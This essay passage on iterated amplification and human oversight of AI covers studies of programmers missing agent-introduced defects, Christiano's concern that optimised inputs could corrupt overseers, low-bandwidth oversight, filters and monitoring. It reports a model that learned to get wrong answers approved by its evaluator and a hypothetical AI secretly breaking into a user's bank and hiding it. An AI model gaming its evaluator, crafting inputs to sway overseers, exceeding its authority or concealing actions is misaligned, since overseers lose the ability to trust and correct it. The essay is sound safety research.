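Programmers who supervise AI agents now do a job much like H's. They give an agent part of a task and must decide whether to build on its work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled study, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

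Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In the calculation above, a planner who caught wrong replies at that rate would produce a composite that was wrong about 17% of the time, well above X's own 10%. The researchers chose defects that were hard to notice, so this result doesn't estimate how often people would catch X's ordinary errors, but it shows that the break-even rate of two-thirds is not easy to reach.

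Carelessness explains few of the misses. Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those they did something generic, such as running the given example again or telling the agent to check its work. In 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect, although people misread it five times. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes this fault, but testing a cancelled charge does not, even though it seems sensible. A planner who asks X "Are you sure?" about the night workers is making a generic check. It would be better to ask how many of them have a driving licence.

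Participants were also confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same when they asked 86 programmers to judge assertions (statements about what a piece of code should do) written by a language model. The programmers judged about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones correctly, with similar confidence in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. A developer therefore cannot rely on H's confidence to find the records that need a second look.

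Another result from Dissanayake and colleagues is more worrying for a long training run, though it rests on very few people. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. If vigilance fades after a single success, it will be lowest late in training, when nearly all of X's replies are correct. But participants also improved during the study, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. Practice and feedback may both have contributed.

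People also check some parts of an assistant's work less carefully than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. This suggests that a planner could examine the composite's final recommendation carefully and still approve the replies that led to it with little scrutiny.

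Replacing the planner with a model might not help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace each error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to its source. Errors typically began in the first fifth of a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents act on such evidence and succeed.

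### Which remedies would carry over

Paying people for accuracy is the simplest remedy, but it has the weakest record. The second group of recruits in the web-research study earned an extra $15 for every correct answer and still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The extra research list no longer did harm in that group, but the payment may not explain this, because the researchers had also changed the instructions. Wen and colleagues also paid evaluators more for correct judgements. Payment can increase effort, but the programmers who ran the wrong test on the billing code were already making an effort. Paying for accuracy also requires somebody to know the right answer, and nobody knows it for the transit question.

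Giving H arguments for both sides has better support. H could ask one copy of X for the best case that the night workers have other transport, and another copy for the best case that they don't. This would double the number of calls to X, which is manageable. The method works only when H can name the alternatives, so it suits "Which design costs less?" better than "Who would be worse off?" Training X to argue well for false answers could also make its mistakes more persuasive elsewhere.

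A developer could instead hide X's verdict and show H only the evidence. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker when they could see its label, explanation and confidence. Showing only its search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the risk that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer, which would cancel the benefit of having a person involved. Asking H to form an opinion first is not enough, since participants in both Recchia studies had done that.

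In amplification, even when the verdict is hidden, H may still have to trust X's answers to subquestions. H can ask for the survey's figures instead of asking whether night workers own cars, but those figures may also come from X. Hiding the verdict works fully only where H can consult something X did not write, as the scripts could with their lookups. H may also guess which answer X would give, and Recchia and colleagues warn that even a guess could bias a judge.

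Independent checks address this more directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to win the approval of an AI evaluator. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get wrong answers approved. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. Those questions had known answers; for transit, the nearest equivalent is to have a second team answer a random sample of subquestions from original documents, without seeing X's replies. If H supplies 24,000 decisions, as in the shortest-path task, checking one reply per hundred decisions would mean checking 240 replies. At twenty minutes per reply, that would take 80 hours.

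The same team could plant wrong replies among X's real ones and count how many H catches. The developer could then estimate the catch rate, on which the whole loop depends, and seeing regular errors might keep H alert. H could also be paid for accuracy, because the team would know the right answers. The developer would have to exclude from X's training data any final answer based on a planted error that H missed. The planted errors would also need to resemble X's own, which is difficult because the most important of X's errors are those nobody has noticed yet.

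## Inputs that could corrupt the human, and limits on what the human sees

A planner who accepts a false reply about car ownership is mistaken, but she still wants the city to have a good transit system. Christiano also worried about inputs that could make a well-meaning person stop trying to help. In his early 2018 essay *Universality and security amplification*, he calls such an input an attack and defines it as a sequence of messages that causes someone to stop cooperating. Cooperating here means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

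Majority votes don't protect against inputs that corrupt the human, for the same reason that they don't remove systematic errors. If a clever argument would persuade a planner to sabotage the work, it would also persuade ten copies of her who read it.

Nobody has shown that a short text can corrupt a careful person in this way. The worry comes from the argument that some inputs would corrupt almost anyone, and that a big enough tree of people, or a hard enough search for good answers, will eventually produce one. The person who reads it can then write messages that corrupt others. Saunders thought this could begin by chance or because an outsider planted the input in the original question.

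### How the risk grows with the tree

If calls to H are independent and each has a chance p of corrupting H, the chance that at least one of n calls corrupts H is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a p of one in a million and a tree in which every question above the bottom level splits into three.

| Levels in the tree | Calls to H | Chance of at least one corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 0.01% |
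| 10 | 29,524 | 3% |
| 13 | 797,161 | 55% |
| 15 | 7,174,453 | 99.9% |

Letting a model make most of these calls doesn't remove the risk. Christiano noted that an input that makes people behave badly would have the same effect on a competent imitation of them.

The formula treats every input as a random draw, but most questions in a transit tree would be dull ones about construction costs and passenger numbers. If p is zero for those, asking more of them doesn't increase the risk. Christiano thought it was better to measure how hard it is to find a bad input. If finding one is exponentially hard, nobody will come across one in practice.

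Training by reward could favour answers that corrupt the evaluator, just as it can favour answers that fool her, even if a random question would almost never corrupt her. The case for worrying about corruption is therefore much stronger for a system that searches hard for approval than for a tree of people who send one another ordinary questions.

### Whether people are that fragile, and whether corruption would spread

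Wei Dai argued that people probably share a weakness of machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training examples. Human judgement may be sensible only in a small range of situations. Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't know enough to judge. Such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved.

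Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He gave cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people defeating this safeguard in others. These show that people can be led badly astray, but a cult can work on its recruits for months, while a person in the tree might have fifteen minutes and no memory of earlier questions. Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, though he thought the problem and its possible solutions were quite different from those in machine learning.

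Another objection is that a damaging input has to survive rewording to spread, because people in the tree mostly write their own questions and replies. A commenter on HCH argued that a finely tuned input would be unlikely to survive, because a small change would stop it working. The patterns that survive are the ones that people drift back towards, and the commenter expected them to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11".

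Suppose each planner adds 5% to the cost estimate she receives, to be safe. After ten planners, €700 million has become about €1,140 million, though nobody has been dishonest. In a tree without an adversary, this kind of drift seems more likely than sabotage. The objection is less reassuring if someone has designed the input to survive rewording, or if people can forward text unchanged.

### Reading a lot or reading very little

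Saunders distinguished two kinds of oversight. Under high-bandwidth oversight, H may read as much of any text as fits in the time allowed, which could range from fifteen minutes to a day. Under low-bandwidth oversight, H may see only inputs from a finite set. This limit covers both the question and the replies to subquestions. H can still pass other material to helpers without looking at it.

A high-bandwidth planner could read a consultant's ten-page memo on the two transit designs, while a low-bandwidth planner would pass the memo to helpers without reading it. She could ask one helper to find the cost of each design, and another whether the first figure is larger than the second. She might see only the answer "yes".

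Saunders thought Christiano believed that high-bandwidth oversight would probably fail after enough rounds of amplification, because some input would corrupt the human. He also stressed that people could easily find the method plausible while imagining a human who reads freely, and then treat Christiano's confidence as further support, even though Christiano was confident in a much more restricted version.

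### Making a group harder to corrupt than its members

Christiano calls the aim of these restrictions security amplification, which means combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He imagines someone who fails when they read a particular phrase. If each helper reads only one word, and others work out how the words fit together without seeing them all, the group can process a sentence containing the phrase without anyone reading the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the group itself to produce the phrase in a message to one of its members.

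Christiano defined a question's complexity using a thought experiment. Suppose a person is asked to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't malicious. If the person would pick question Q with probability μ(Q), the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q). A question with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being picked has a complexity of 10 bits.

Suppose the simplest question that would corrupt a person has complexity kᴬ. If a group of people can split every harder question into pieces with complexity below kᴬ, nobody in the group has to read anything dangerous. The group can therefore safely handle some questions that would have corrupted one person, and a group built from such groups should be safer still.

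But a subquestion is not always simpler than the question it came from. In Christiano's definition, half of the random picks come from choosing a question and then choosing one of its subquestions. If each question has 16 subquestions, each one receives 1/32 of its parent's probability. So a subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent only if at least 32 equally likely questions could have led to it. "How many people live near this stop?" could come from hundreds of questions about transport, housing or schools. But "Does the bridge closure on page 83 rule out the first design?" is specific to the question it came from, so it may be no simpler than that question.

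Christiano said that this could not be the right definition and that he expected someone to find a better one. He had also proposed meta-execution, a procedure in which people work on small parts of an input and no one sees the whole. He later wrote that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

The approach also has to start with a person who is fairly hard to corrupt, and each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Ten rounds of doubling make an attack 1,024 times as hard, while ten rounds that each add the original difficulty make it only 11 times as hard.

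Some false arguments might stay convincing however finely people divide them. Christiano recognised that such an argument would limit what security amplification could achieve, but he found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong example and wasn't sure that an argument like this should count as an attack. The obfuscated arguments that he and Barnes later studied come close to being examples. Every step looks sound but the conclusion is false, and splitting the argument into steps doesn't reveal the error. These arguments mislead people without making them malicious.

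### What it would cost to check every input

Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ randomly chosen questions to contain no attack on a careful overseer. He felt "pretty unsafe" at 10³⁰ and didn't know where between the two attacks would begin to appear. These were intuitions about random samples, which Saunders restated as sizes for the finite set of inputs that H may see. Choosing one item from a set of 10⁸ takes about 27 bits of information, and choosing one from 10³⁰ takes about 100. Saunders gave some rough equivalents:

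| Type of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

These limits become tighter when H must consider several messages together. If a planner sees a question and three replies, and only 10⁸ combinations are allowed, each message must come from a list of about 100.

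At one minute each, checking 10⁸ inputs would take about 1.7 million hours, or roughly 830 years of full-time work for one person and ten months for a thousand people. At €30 an hour, it would cost €50 million, which a large developer could afford. Checking 10³⁰ inputs is impossible, because it would take more than 200 trillion years even if everyone on Earth worked without a break.

Christiano estimated that one person generating a random question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to reach 10⁸. He suggested that they instead produce many questions at a time and test only the suspicious ones. He thought that with a little deliberate selection, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as with random sampling. With a hundredfold gain, ten people could do the equivalent of 10⁸ random tests in six months.

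A random sample gives a weaker guarantee than a complete check. If 10⁸ random questions include no attacks, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10⁸ of all such questions are attacks. At that rate, the tree with 15 levels could have a 19% chance of at least one corruption, even if its questions were no more likely to be attacks than random ones. A system that searches for high scores could do worse, because its questions would not be random.

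Checking a complete list of inputs removes the uncertainty about sampling, but only if the testers can recognise corruption. Someone who had become dishonest might still give a normal answer during the test. The developer also has to assume that people will react to an input the same way next month, or after a long day of other inputs.

### What a restricted person can no longer do

A complete check would also produce a lookup table, which Saunders pointed out could replace the human. A low-bandwidth human therefore couldn't do any job that the table couldn't do.

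Christiano saw a possible advantage in this. If a small table, used enough times, could support arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, researchers would have found a simple core of reasoning that they could study and verify. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understood, rather than a messy one learned from humans.

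Limiting what each person sees prevents them from using skills that require seeing the whole task. Dai's example was a translator who has learned French from thousands of sentences but cannot state the rules she follows. If each helper sees only a few words, nobody can use her feel for a complete sentence. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse. With enough restriction, the group might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the person in this position an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries.

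In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (April 2018), Dai argued that restricting what people see would damage corrigibility as well as expertise. By corrigibility he roughly meant being helpful to users while keeping them in control. A person who tries to do this draws on a sense of what people usually want, when a request is ambiguous, and which considerations matter most. Much of that knowledge may be as hard to put into words as the translator's. If the mayor asks for a transit system that "works for everyone", a planner who sees the whole request knows not to take it literally, but people who see only fragments of it might not notice the ambiguity.

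Christiano hoped that the finished system could recover lost knowledge from outside sources, including human experts. Dai replied that the same problem would arise with those experts. If the system shows an expert large, complicated inputs, it may corrupt the expert and then learn from the corrupted answers, but if it shows only small pieces, it won't get the knowledge it needs.

The two also disagreed about how much harm a misunderstanding would do. Dai imagined asking an AI system to make money for him, and the system secretly breaking into his bank because it didn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. He thought developers could probably avoid it, and that it was not severe enough to make the system irreparably unsafe. If the system hid the theft to stop the user from correcting it, he would call that a failure of corrigibility, which he thought was easier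 to avoid because it required the system to do something actively wrong.

This distinction answers part of Dai's objection, but only if H can apply it. A planner who cannot see the context may not know whether leaving a figure out of a report is a harmless simplification or a way to keep the mayor from objecting.

Saunders described the trade-off in similar terms. A system that gives people plenty of information could be competent but open to corruption, while a highly restricted one could be well intentioned but incompetent. He was unsure whether any point in between was good enough on both counts. In November 2025, Dai linked to his essay again in a list of problems he had tried to make clear to others.

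### Recognising a cat one pixel at a time

Recognising an image through such a narrow channel seems impossible. Christiano tested this informally with a game inspired by Irving's work on debate. Two players who have seen an image argue about what it contains, and the judge can look at only one pixel, at the end.

One player says the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They might next dispute where one of those lines runs, and then whether a particular pixel is dark, which the judge settles by looking at the pixel. Christiano played three rounds and thought the honest player could win quite easily.

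The final question fits within the limit of 10⁸ possible inputs. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 positions, so with 16 shades of grey there are about a million possible claims of the form "this pixel has this shade". The complete image would not fit, because it contains about 262,000 bits and a choice among 10⁸ inputs conveys only about 27.

Amplification would have to work in the other direction, from pixels to edges to ears to a cat. If people repeatedly divided the image into quarters, they would reach single pixels after eight splits. The full tree would contain 87,381 questions, while a debate could follow one path of nine questions.

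Christiano thought the game strongly suggested that amplification could classify the image, which seems too confident after three rounds. The honest player had already seen the cat and knew which corner to mention, whereas people who begin with pixels have to discover which of many thousands of edges belong to an ear. The game shows that simple facts can support a claim about an image, but it gives much less evidence about whether people who see only those facts could find the claim.

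The transit question has an additional difficulty, because there is no pixel that would settle whether a shorter commute justifies a year of roadworks.

### Screening messages and monitoring people

Hubinger thought low-bandwidth oversight was unlikely to be competitive with other ways of building AI. He later said he generally considered high-bandwidth oversight necessary and doubted that low-bandwidth oversight could do very much. He preferred to deal with strange inputs by filtering out dangerous messages and letting people read the remaining text in its ordinary form. Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided between the two approaches when he last discussed them.

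Saunders suggested filters for systems that learn from approval or debate. An automatic check could accept only direct quotations from human texts or messages from a library written by people in advance. Alternatively, a sceptical person could quickly discard anything they didn't understand, and a model trained to imitate that person could discard anything unlike its training examples. He said he had no detailed model of how this would work and that it might fail in some obvious way.

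A filter that stops 99% of corrupting messages would reduce the chance of at least one corruption in the tree with 15 levels from 99.9% to about 7%. This assumes that the filter works equally well against every such message, but training that favours high scores may select for messages that pass the filter and also corrupt H. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that even superintelligent systems may never become robust to deliberately chosen inputs, so a learned filter could have weaknesses too. The paper recommends looking for alignment methods that still work when some of their components are vulnerable.

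Filters also remove harmless messages. If a filter wrongly discards 1% of them, a tree of 121 questions has about a 70% chance of losing at least one. The losses would probably not be random, because a question about night workers or an ambulance bridge is more likely to look unusual than one about construction costs.

Saunders reported that Christiano had also considered accepting that H can be corrupted and training the finished X to behave acceptably even on its worst inputs. Developers would then need a reliable way to find those inputs and judge X's behaviour on them.

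In the *AMA*, Christiano took corruption by heavily optimised outputs more seriously than any other risk from H, and he relied on monitoring to catch it. Monitoring should work well for threats or bribes, but less well if the corrupted person believes they are doing the right thing. Managers who investigate by reading the same message might also be affected. They could begin by looking only at changes in H's decisions, though an honest change of mind might look much the same.

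It is also unclear whether monitors would keep up as X improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled chains of AI overseers, each helping to supervise a stronger system. The final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%. Even with the best number of steps, oversight succeeded between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game, and the rate fell further for stronger systems. The games did not test whether an AI system could corrupt a person, so these percentages don't directly measure that risk. However, they are evidence against assuming that a chain of supervisors will stay reliable merely because each one oversees a system only slightly stronger than itself.

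By 2023 Christiano thought iterated amplification was unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. He named obfuscated arguments, rather than the corruption of H, as a big part of the obstacle, but had seen little sign that they were a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people.
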